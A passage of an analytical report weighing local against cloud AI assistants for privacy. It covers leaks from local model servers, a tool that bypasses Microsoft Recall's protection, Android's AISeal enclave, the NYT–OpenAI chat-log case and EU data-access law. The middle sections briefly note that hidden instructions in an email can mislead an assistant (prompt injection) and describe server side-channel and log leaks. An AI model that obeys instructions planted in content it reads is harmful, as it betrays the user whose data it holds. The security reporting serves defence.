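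A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Researchers could use SPIEval's apps, with added questions that require a count, to test models with about 4, 9 and 30 billion parameters alongside the best current cloud models. They would give every model the same search tools and measure each one's time and energy use. They would then repeat the test with the relevant records supplied, as Ye and colleagues did for large models. If the local models nearly caught up then, better search software could let users keep their data at home without waiting for better models. If they remained far behind, users with demanding tasks would have to wait or send their records to the cloud.

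## Is personal data safer on the device or with the provider?

Personal records are safer when one fewer company holds them, as supporters of local assistants argue, but only if the device is reasonably secure. Even a perfect local model would be a poor choice for private mail if the laptop it ran on were easier to break into than a data centre.

Using a cloud assistant doesn't remove the device's risks. Malware on a laptop can steal a signed-in ChatGPT session from the browser and use it to read old chats or ask the assistant to search the user's mail. A cloud user therefore depends on the security of both the laptop and the provider, while a local user depends only on the laptop's. But a local assistant usually needs an export or an index, which puts a new copy of the records on the laptop. Switching to a local assistant makes the data safer if the provider's risks are greater than the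 risk added by that copy.

### What local model software leaves behind

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, three popular programs for running models at home. They put a random identifier in each prompt and later searched for it in places where it should no longer have been. They looked at four points where private text could escape.

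Running a downloaded model on the device means loading a file that somebody else made, and a malicious file might take over the program that opens it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the program llama.cpp with malformed files more than 12 million times over 24 hours. None of the files loaded, and none crashed the program. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because other researchers have found flaws in this kind of software before.

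After the model answered, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the server's memory, because the software copies the text several times while preparing it for the model and doesn't overwrite the memory afterward. When 12 clients used one server in turn, text from 11 of them was still recoverable at the end. A patch that wiped some of the memory locations holding these copies removed 69% of the leftover text, but some text from the same 11 clients survived. The researchers found no copies after the server stopped.

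**Files on disk.** By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they were still readable days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the program stopped the logging. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such log for Ollama.

**Separation between clients.** If the operator of a llama.cpp server has turned on conversation saving, any client with a valid key could restore another client's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 the model then repeated the other client's secret. A client could also test guesses about what others had asked, because the server responds faster to a prompt whose opening it has already processed. With one model, the first word took 47 milliseconds for a repeated opening and 1,150 milliseconds for a new one.

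These problems matter much more on a shared server than on one person's laptop:

| Problem | One user on a private laptop | A shared or exposed server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts left in memory | Useful to a malicious program already running under the user's account | Prompts from many people build up while the server runs |
| Plain-text log | Useful to anyone who can open the user's files | One log may contain several people's prompts |
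| Restoring saved conversations | No effect, since there is no other client | Any client with a key can do it if saving is on |
| Guessing from response times | Little effect | Clients can test guesses about each other |

A malicious program that can read the log can usually also open a folder of exported mail, so the log adds little to the damage for a ReQAP user. The log matters more to someone who typed a private medical question and believed no record of it existed.

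Some home servers are open to strangers. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They didn't try to read conversations on any of them, so the count doesn't show how many people have lost data. A personal assistant rarely needs a server that is open to the whole internet, and Ollama's isn't by default.

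The monitoring did support the main claim made for local models, that prompts stay on the device. Ollama did not try to contact an outside server during 205 monitored sessions, and the researchers saw no prompts leave the machine from LM Studio either. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says that a local model tends to be the most private way to use AI, but that data can still leak if the model uses other tools, such as a web search.

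### Recall and the value of a local archive

Microsoft's Recall is a local archive that alarmed security experts. It takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and stores the result in a database on the PC, so users can search for things they have seen. After the first version drew objections, Microsoft encrypted the database, filtered out sensitive content such as financial information, and required users to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks their face or fingerprint. It also turned Recall off by default, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*. Owners of Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs began receiving Recall as an optional feature in April 2025, GeekWire (2026) reports.

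Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, then built TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that gets around the encryption without breaking it. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*, the tool runs silently in the background and opens Recall, so that Windows asks the user to sign in. Once the user does, the tool copies the decrypted data. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that it takes the data from the Windows process that receives it from the protected store, and that it needs no administrator rights. Hagenah told TechSpot that the protection of the stored data is fairly robust, and wrote that the weakness is in how the data is delivered from the store.

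Microsoft says this is not a vulnerability, because the tool has to run as the signed-in user and Recall is working as documented. Malware running as the user can already take the files on the PC and capture whatever the user does from then on. Recall also gives it a searchable record of past screens, including messages and web pages the user never saved. A folder of ordinary exports would be even easier to steal, since malware wouldn't have to wait for a fingerprint.

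Hagenah's demonstration tool proves that malware could take an assistant's files, but it provides no evidence of how often criminals do so. Microsoft is now testing Context Vault, a more limited alternative to Recall, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

Besides malware, data on a device may be exposed to people who have permission to use it. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) gives examples such as an abusive partner who shares the computer or an administrator at work. Such a person could search the assistant's history without breaking into anything. Journalists, doctors and lawyers may also face orders to open a local index.

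Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, used public documentation to rate four systems on five criteria, including data access, retention and accountability. Recall, which runs on the PC, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs in the cloud, received the same rating on every criterion. The ratings reflect what the companies have documented, not how well the protections work, and systems with the same rating can have quite different controls. Still, the ratings suggest that a user can't judge a system's privacy by its location alone.

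### Encrypted messages and assistants that read them

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, not the company that carries the messages. Signal, a messaging app built around this encryption, objects to assistants that read the whole device. In 2025 its president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that AI agents need such broad access to apps and data that they break down the separation between apps and the operating system. The same year, Signal's Windows app began blocking screenshots by default to keep messages out of Recall.

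The assistant doesn't have to break the encryption, because it reads messages after the phone has decrypted them. Writing for the EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. They find AI features less concerning when all the computing happens on the device. If the model is local, the company that carries the messages still can't read them, and neither can an assistant provider.

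A local assistant can also weaken privacy by keeping information after the original is deleted. Suppose Anna sends a message that disappears from the chat after a day, but the recipient's assistant has already added it to an index. The copy remains, and Anna has no way of knowing. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, describe a similar problem with the summaries that assistants write for themselves. Deleting a record doesn't delete what the assistant has derived from it. If an assistant has noted that, for medical reasons, its user can't have morning appointments, it may act on that note long after the user has deleted the doctor's email.

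### A vault inside the phone

Android's developers have a partial answer to malware. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 7 October 2026) introduced AISeal, which puts an assistant's data in a protected virtual machine. This is in effect a second computer inside the phone, with its own memory that the main operating system can't read. Google designed it to keep personal data safe even if an attacker has taken over the whole main system.

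The vault can hold an encrypted database of the user's mail, messages and calendar events. In the full design, a model would also run inside it. To summarise the user's day, an assistant would search the database and write the summary in the vault, and only the summary would leave it. For the football question, the main system would receive only the number six.

This is stronger than Recall's design, where decrypted records pass to an ordinary Windows process. The software that separates the two systems, pKVM, has also earned a security certification called SESIP Level 5. According to SecurityWeek, evaluators at this level test for resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate covers pKVM but not everything developers will build on it.

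AISeal leaves several risks in place:

- Running models inside the vault is still a future step. Until then, an assistant presumably has to pass some records to a model outside it.
- The mail app keeps its own copy of the mail outside the vault, where malware that controls the phone may be able to read it.
- Malware could read an answer when it appears on the screen, and might be able to ask questions in the user's name.
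- A partner who knows the phone's PIN can simply ask the assistant.
- Hidden instructions in an email could still mislead the model, since the email itself is in the vault.

Users also have to trust Google and the phone's manufacturer. The Android Open Source Project states that a phone will start a protected virtual machine only if one of these two companies has signed the machine's software. This blocks an attacker's version but, as with sealed servers, not a harmful version that the companies approve. AISeal also does not protect someone running LM Studio on a laptop.

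### What providers keep

Storing data with a large provider has some advantages over keeping it on a home computer. Large providers employ people to watch for intruders day and night and can fix a flaw on all their servers at once, while many home users put off updates for weeks. A user who loses a laptop doesn't lose the chats stored in the cloud.

But providers keep more than users may expect. Even "temporary" chats stay on the servers for 72 hours with Gemini and 30 days with ChatGPT and Claude, according to the EFF guide, which advises against thinking of these chats as private. Most AI companies also have staff or contractors read some conversations to check the model's work. Opting out of training doesn't stop the company from storing the data for other reasons.

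Stored chats can leak by accident as well as through a break-in. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. Users have also exposed their own conversations by sharing them through public links that later appeared in search results.

A provider may also have to keep data it would rather delete. When a court ordered OpenAI to save its users' deleted chats, OpenAI warned that storing them longer would create new risks of a breach, The Decoder reports.

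### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The order came from a copyright lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to search ChatGPT conversations for copies of its articles, so the chats of people unconnected with the dispute became potential evidence.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had chosen to delete. *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025) dates the order to 13 May 2025. OpenAI objected that this would force it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allows it to keep data for legal proceedings.

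The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement sets no end date for this. OpenAI must also keep saving new logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, most of them apparently news sites.

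The two sides also disagreed about which logs OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI argued for a limit of 20 million, but later resisted handing over that many complete conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain why users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted how the logs could be used. OpenAI says that Wang also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce 5 million of its users' conversations in another case.

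The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out customers of ChatGPT's business and education versions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, Data Privacy and Security Insider reports, and OpenAI has complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In late October 2026, the two sides were still litigating whether copyright law allows AI companies to train on news articles.

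The newspaper's lawyers work under tight access controls, so this wasn't a public leak, and OpenAI removed or masked personal details first. But Lermen and colleagues identified people from anonymised interviews, which suggests that such masking can fail. The 20 million chats predate OpenAI's Gmail connector, so they should contain mostly what people typed or pasted. But the chats saved in the summer of 2025 may include mail that ChatGPT retrieved.

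A local assistant would have kept its users out of this case. The newspaper could get millions of conversations through a single order to the company, but it would not have sued millions of people to get conversations stored on their laptops.

Local storage protects a person much less when a court or the police are interested in them in particular. According to the EFF guide, police can often get data from an AI company with a subpoena or a search warrant, without the user's device. To get a local archive, they need the device or its owner's cooperation. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of somebody they arrest. But if the phone holds years of mail, messages and workouts in one index, a warrant would give them a great deal. In a lawsuit, a court can also order people to hand over their own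 files.

### Which threats each location reduces

| Threat | Where the data is safer | Who is affected most |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in or accidental leak at the assistant provider | On the device | All of the provider's users |
| Staff review, or a change in the provider's terms | On the device | People who discuss health, money or other people |
| A court order for many users' chats | On the device | People with no connection to the case |
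| A search aimed at one person | Little difference, though the provider can hand over data without the user's help | Journalists, activists and suspects |
| Malware on the device | Probably with the provider, if the device would otherwise hold a large unprotected archive | People who install untrusted software or skip updates |
| A partner or employer with access to the device | With the provider, if the account has a separate password and the device isn't signed in | Abuse survivors and employees |
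| A lost or broken device | With the provider, unless the user has an encrypted disk and a backup | People with a single device |

Local processing is probably safer for a careful user with an up-to-date, encrypted laptop that nobody else uses, because it removes the provider's risks and adds few new ones. It is a worse choice for somebody whose partner knows all their passwords or whose employer manages the laptop, although a cloud account may not be safe for them either.

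Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of loss happens, but an invented example shows which figures matter. Suppose malware infects 2% of laptops in a year and takes the assistant's archive in half of those cases. A local user's annual risk is then 1%. Suppose also that the provider has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that exposes a tenth of its users. A cloud user's annual risk from break-ins is then 0.5%, half the local user's. If malware also steals the signed-in chat session on a quarter of infected laptops, cloud users face another 0.5%, and the two risks are about equal.

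Researchers would therefore need to know how often malware takes local archives compared with chat sessions, and how many records victims lose each time. Security companies that study stolen data could count both. Providers would have to publish how many accounts intruders had read, in addition to the figures on government requests that OpenAI and Anthropic already release. Current incident databases can't supply these numbers. OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, records Hagenah's demonstration, in which no user lost data. Useful records would include the number of victims and the number of people using each kind of assistant, since ten thefts among a thousand local users would mean a far higher risk per user than ten among a billion ChatGPT users.

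## Will services release the data, and how much work does it take to get it?

Every design that avoids trusting one company with all of a user's data needs other companies to cooperate. A program on a laptop can't count football matches that the workout service won't export, and a federated assistant can't query a mail app that offers no suitable function. European law is most useful for getting a copy of the data as a file, and gives users much less of the live access that an assistant needs to stay current.

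### Rights to a file and rights to live access

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people two rights to a copy of their data. Article 15 lets them ask a company for all the personal data it holds about them, including conclusions it has drawn. Article 20, on portability, requires the company to supply a structured, machine-readable file, but only of data the person "provided", and only if the company processes that data by automated means under consent or a contract. The EU's privacy regulators count heart rates recorded by a watch as provided, but not a fitness score that the company calculates from them.

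The company has a month to reply, or three for complex requests. A month's wait is acceptable for the football question but too long for "Has my flight moved?" Users can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company where technically feasible, but under the regulation's preamble, companies don't have to build compatible systems.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further, but only for "gatekeepers", a handful of very large platforms. Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and any company a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the user has provided or generated, which is almost exactly what a connector needs. The requirement applies only to services the European Commission has designated. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google's designated services as Search, Maps,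 YouTube, Play, Chrome, Android, Shopping and advertising. Gmail and Calendar, which matter far more for the football question, are not on the list.

A third law, the Data Act, has covered connected devices such as sports watches since September 2025. Owners can have the data sent to a company they choose, other than a gatekeeper, and continuously where feasible. So a small developer's assistant could receive workout data under this law, but Gemini and Siri could not.

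| Source | File on request | Legal right to live access |
|---|---|---|
| Workouts from a sports watch | Yes | Yes, where feasible |
| Gmail and Google Calendar | Yes | Only through Android phones, from August 2027 |
| Posts on Facebook or Instagram | Yes | Yes |
| Posts on a small social network | Yes | No |

California's privacy law also entitles people to a copy of their data in a portable format, but companies have 45 days to reply, can extend this to 90, and need not answer the same person more than twice a year. Small companies are mostly exempt. The law doesn't require continuous access, as the DMA does, so a Californian who wants live data depends on whatever API the service chooses to offer.

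### How much an assistant may collect

The GDPR also limits what the companies that receive the data can do. Article 5 requires them to process no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and Article 25 requires them to build this limit into their products and default settings. An assistant provider that fetched 600 emails to find six dinners could have trouble justifying it if a narrower search would have worked. The provider could respond that a narrower search misses relevant details, such as the pizza oven. The two articles favour designs that move less data, such as federated access, but don't require any of them.

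A user who keeps friends' messages on a laptop and asks a local model about them is very probably covered by the GDPR's exemption for "purely personal or household activity". The regulation's preamble gives private correspondence and address books as examples. The regulators' 2017 guidelines on portability also allow a user's export to contain other people's data, provided the user alone controls it and uses it for household needs. They forbid a company that receives the export to use that data for its own purposes.

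The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It did not cover a Swedish woman who described her fellow church volunteers on a public website, or a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. By the same reasoning, it would not cover an assistant that posted details from friends' messages online, and it probably would not cover one that indexed a work mailbox. The exemption applies to the user, not to the assistant's provider, which must comply with the GDPR even when all its customers are private individuals.

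A change proposed by the Commission in November 2025 could make exports harder to get. In 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled that a patient could demand a copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. Under the Commission's wording, a company could refuse an Article 15 request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A user who wants ten years of records for an assistant arguably wants convenience rather than data protection. The wording did not extend this to portability requests under Article 20, so citing that article would be safer. The same month, EU lawmakers adopted a rule that will normally give regulators 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, starting in April 2027. This should help people who complain about an incomplete export from a company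 based in another country.

### Opening Android to other assistants

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper with an operating system to give other companies free access to the features its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for AI assistants on Android, and it adopted a binding decision on 16 July. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features, many of which only Gemini can currently use.

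Several of these would remove obstacles to a private assistant. Assistants that users install themselves will be able to call AppFunctions, the functions that apps offer to Gemini, and Google has to provide them for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Messages. These assistants will also be able to search in one place the data that apps keep on the phone, use Google's on-device models on equal terms or install their own, and keep working in the background. A small company could then build an assistant that labels the day's mail overnight and answers the football question without sending any records off the phone.

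But the decision binds Google, not the other companies whose apps hold the data. Users will be able to share an app's data only if its developer has also agreed, so the developer of a workout tracker can refuse.

Google may also restrict five of the 11 features, including AppFunctions and the central search, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, accept applications from 1 May and answer them within four weeks. The features are due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The conditions that Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes from the decision include "advanced reasoning capabilities" for acting on what the user wants. A program like ReQAP, which answers questions but takes no actions, might not meet this condition and would then need to use the separate procedure for other kinds of service.

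Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google appealed the Commission's decision to the Court of Justice in September, saying it would weaken vital security protections on Android. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so the deadlines stand for now. The proceedings that led to the decision can't result in a fine, but a gatekeeper that ignores the decision risks a separate case and a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

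Apple responded to the same article by keeping the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU, so for now the duty to share has left European iPhone owners with fewer assistants. Apple (2026) says it offered to build an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features, and to introduce it over 18 months while Siri launched. The Commission refused. According to the Commission's account, reported in MacRumors (2026), Apple could not develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. An 18-month head start is a kind of temporary exemption, so the two accounts may describe the same offer. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found the dispute still unresolved in mid-August.

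### Who should vet the assistants

Google's security argument deserves to be taken seriously, because prompt injection works and an assistant with access to every app is an attractive target. Writing for Android's security team in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object that Google must open the microphone, camera and screen contents to apps that nobody has vetted, because these "ambient" data are not among the five restricted features. They also object that users will be able to bypass certification for the restricted features. A scammer on the phone could talk a frightened person through the steps. They also cite Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle on "consent fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop reading what they approve.

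Twelve outside experts signed the post. Several work for companies that sell security testing or certification, so they have an interest in more of it, though that doesn't make them wrong.

The objection about ambient data is the strongest, but it has little to do with the football question, because an assistant that answers from mail, calendar entries and workouts doesn't need to listen through the microphone. The bypass is harder to judge because it would help scammers, as Kleidermacher and Liderman say, but might also be the only way to run a free program from a university that never applied for a certificate.

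Kleidermacher and Liderman are less convincing on certification. They say that outside authorities could certify an assistant without any oversight by Google, and that Google and the phone makers must keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the decision, Google already has most of this power, since it approves the outside authorities, can revoke a certificate, and can temporarily suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of severe harm to users. The analysis makes the opposite criticism, that Google will be judging its own competitors by standards nobody can measure, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from Article 6(7).

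The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that Google, Apple and Meta helped to found, takes a position between the two. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, its director, Riley (2025), proposes that AI services communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms, and that each party to a transfer vet the other's security and privacy practices by a documented method. In 2024 the organisation was seeking money for a neutral registry of trustworthy recipients, according to its *Digging in on personal AI portability*. The registry would address Google's worry about malicious apps without leaving Google to decide which apps to trust, but it would not stop a trustworthy assistant from following instructions in a malicious email.

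The same article describes a loophole that will matter more as assistants remember more about their users. The Data Transfer Initiative would exempt "derived" data, which a service produces internally and never shows the user. A company could then convert everything it observes into its own internal format, delete the originals and have nothing it was required to hand over. Riley's later principles narrow this loophole by including the personal data that an assistant uses to adapt to its user.

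### What people get when they ask

Soon after the GDPR took effect, Wong and Henderson sent 230 data portability requests to a wide range of companies. The files came back in many formats, some of which did not meet the legal requirements, and some companies confused portability with other GDPR rights. In 2021 Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services and found, to their surprise, that the most popular ones exported more data than their smaller competitors and were also more likely to import it. Economists had expected large companies to release as little as possible. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that the popular services risked little by releasing more, because no infrastructure existed for moving the data directly to a competitor.

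Mail and calendar data is easier to get than data from small workout or restaurant apps, because large companies hold most of it. Even a readable file can lack what the user needs. For example, the Spotify exports of ReQAP's student testers didn't include genres.

Bowyer and colleagues (2022) followed ten people as each requested data from four or five companies, then reviewed the results with them. Many replies were incomplete or of poor quality. The participants had hoped to use their data but mostly couldn't, and they came away trusting the companies less. Ten people are too few for reliable percentages, but few other studies look at what happens after the download.

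The wait for an export varies by service. Apple has told users to allow up to seven days, and Netflix up to 30. Spotify has quoted about five days for the past year's listening and 30 for the full history. Someone who requested all three on the same day might spend a month collecting files that end on different dates. Google's export tool can repeat an export automatically every two months for a year, but the copy can still be up to two months old.

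Nobody publishes a good overall count of how many people request their data. California requires companies with data on at least 10 million of its residents to report how many requests they receive and how long they take to reply. But these figures don't show why people asked, so they can't be used to count how many wanted the data for an AI assistant.

### APIs that replace the export, and their limits

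A portability API lets another program fetch the data, so the user doesn't have to transfer files by hand. Google built one to comply with the DMA. A European user can authorise an app to fetch their Search, Maps, YouTube or Chrome data once, or repeatedly for up to 180 days, after which the app has to ask again. The API covers only the services designated under the DMA, so an app has to get Gmail and Calendar data another way.

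Gmail's ordinary API is open to outside developers, but an app that routes mail through its own servers has to pass a regular security assessment, which costs money. Programs that keep the mail on the user's device are exempt, which favours local assistants. Small open-source projects often avoid Google's review as well by having each user register the program with Google personally, but this only suits people who are comfortable with developer settings.

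Other services have restricted access since AI companies became interested in their data. In November 2024 Strava, a service for recording workouts, prohibited other apps from using data from its API in AI models. Users could still download their own archive and have a local model count last year's football matches, but an assistant connected through the API could not do this. In May 2025 Slack limited many outside apps to 15 messages a minute. At that rate, copying an archive of 10,000 messages takes about 11 hours.

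Meta went further and barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT returned after the EU took action. Such cases suggest that regulators can reopen an interface, but only one company at a time. Users can't rely on access that may end the next time the terms change.

### What users accept

The best evidence on people's attitudes is a survey of 422 people in *"AI is from the devil." Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025). It covered three groups: people who used only cloud chatbots, people who ran a model on their own computer (often in addition to a cloud chatbot), and people who used neither.

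Cloud users rarely typed in identifying details or passwords, but they often shared information about their health, lifestyle, finances and opinions. They were less worried about privacy than non-users. However, a large majority of non-users said they had no need for a chatbot or no opportunity to use one, so privacy wasn't what kept most of them away.

Surprisingly, people who used both local and cloud models shared more with cloud services than cloud-only users did, used them more often, and used them for a wider range of purposes. Zufferey and colleagues described six situations, such as wanting a diagnosis, legal advice or help with an investment, and asked people where they would turn first. Most cloud-only users would not have turned to a chatbot first, but between a quarter and a third of those who used both kinds of model would have done so in any of the six.

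People who run local models therefore seem to be enthusiasts more than people who have abandoned cloud models. If so, a better local assistant might add to what they tell cloud models rather than replace it. The survey can't settle this because it relied on self-reports and asked about facts people typed into a chatbot, not about giving one access to a whole mailbox.

Half of the users said they would be willing to stop for privacy reasons, for example after a data leak. Fewer may actually do so, because giving up a tool they use every day is harder than ticking a box in a survey.

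### The work each design asks for

| Design | Setup | Upkeep | Repeated consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and answer on the device | Request, await and import a file from every service; install a model | Repeat the exports or maintain a program that updates the copy | None |
| Connectors to a cloud model | Sign in to each service once | Reconnect when a permission lapses | For actions such as sending mail |
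| Delegation | Install a local model, choose what to hide, and get the records by export or connector | Check what the local model misses | In some products, whenever a filter flags something |
| Sealed cloud hardware | Own a supported device and turn the feature on | Very little | Occasionally, when a feature uses another company's servers |
| Federated access | Install apps that offer the right functions and allow each one | Very little for the user, but constant work for developers | For each new app, and perhaps for each new kind of question |

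If an export, including the import, takes 15 minutes of a user's time and a connector takes two, then exporting from four services every three months takes four hours a year, while connecting them takes eight minutes once. These figures are invented, but real ones would have to be very different to reverse the order. Effort also varies enormously among the designs that expose the least to the assistant provider. Exporting everything takes more work than any other design, while federated access could be among the easiest if app developers supported it.

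Giving consent also takes work. Asking before every search would cause the fatigue that Rao describes, but asking only once gives the assistant access to the whole mailbox. Settings in ordinary language might help, since a user could say "only look at match weeks". But *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found that such controls are flexible but often ambiguous. For example, a user who tells a chatbot to forget a conversation can't easily know what it has deleted.

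### What would settle the matter

If Android 18 lets a certified local assistant read Gmail and Calendar in the EU in late 2027, researchers could recruit a few hundred ordinary phone owners and give half of them that assistant and the other half a local program that works from exports. Each person would ask questions about their own year, like the football one. The researchers would record how many minutes setup took, which records were missing compared with what each service's own app displays, and how many people were still using the assistant six months later.

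They would also need to count how many workout, calendar and social apps offer their data to assistants other than Gemini. Google's reports may not help much. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft decision would have made all of Google's progress reports public, but the final version requires a public copy of only the last report on each feature unless the Commission asks for more. If most of the apps take part, local assistants will have live access with little work for the user. Otherwise, people will have to keep requesting files, and the survey suggests that few will bother when a cloud assistant needs only a sign-in.
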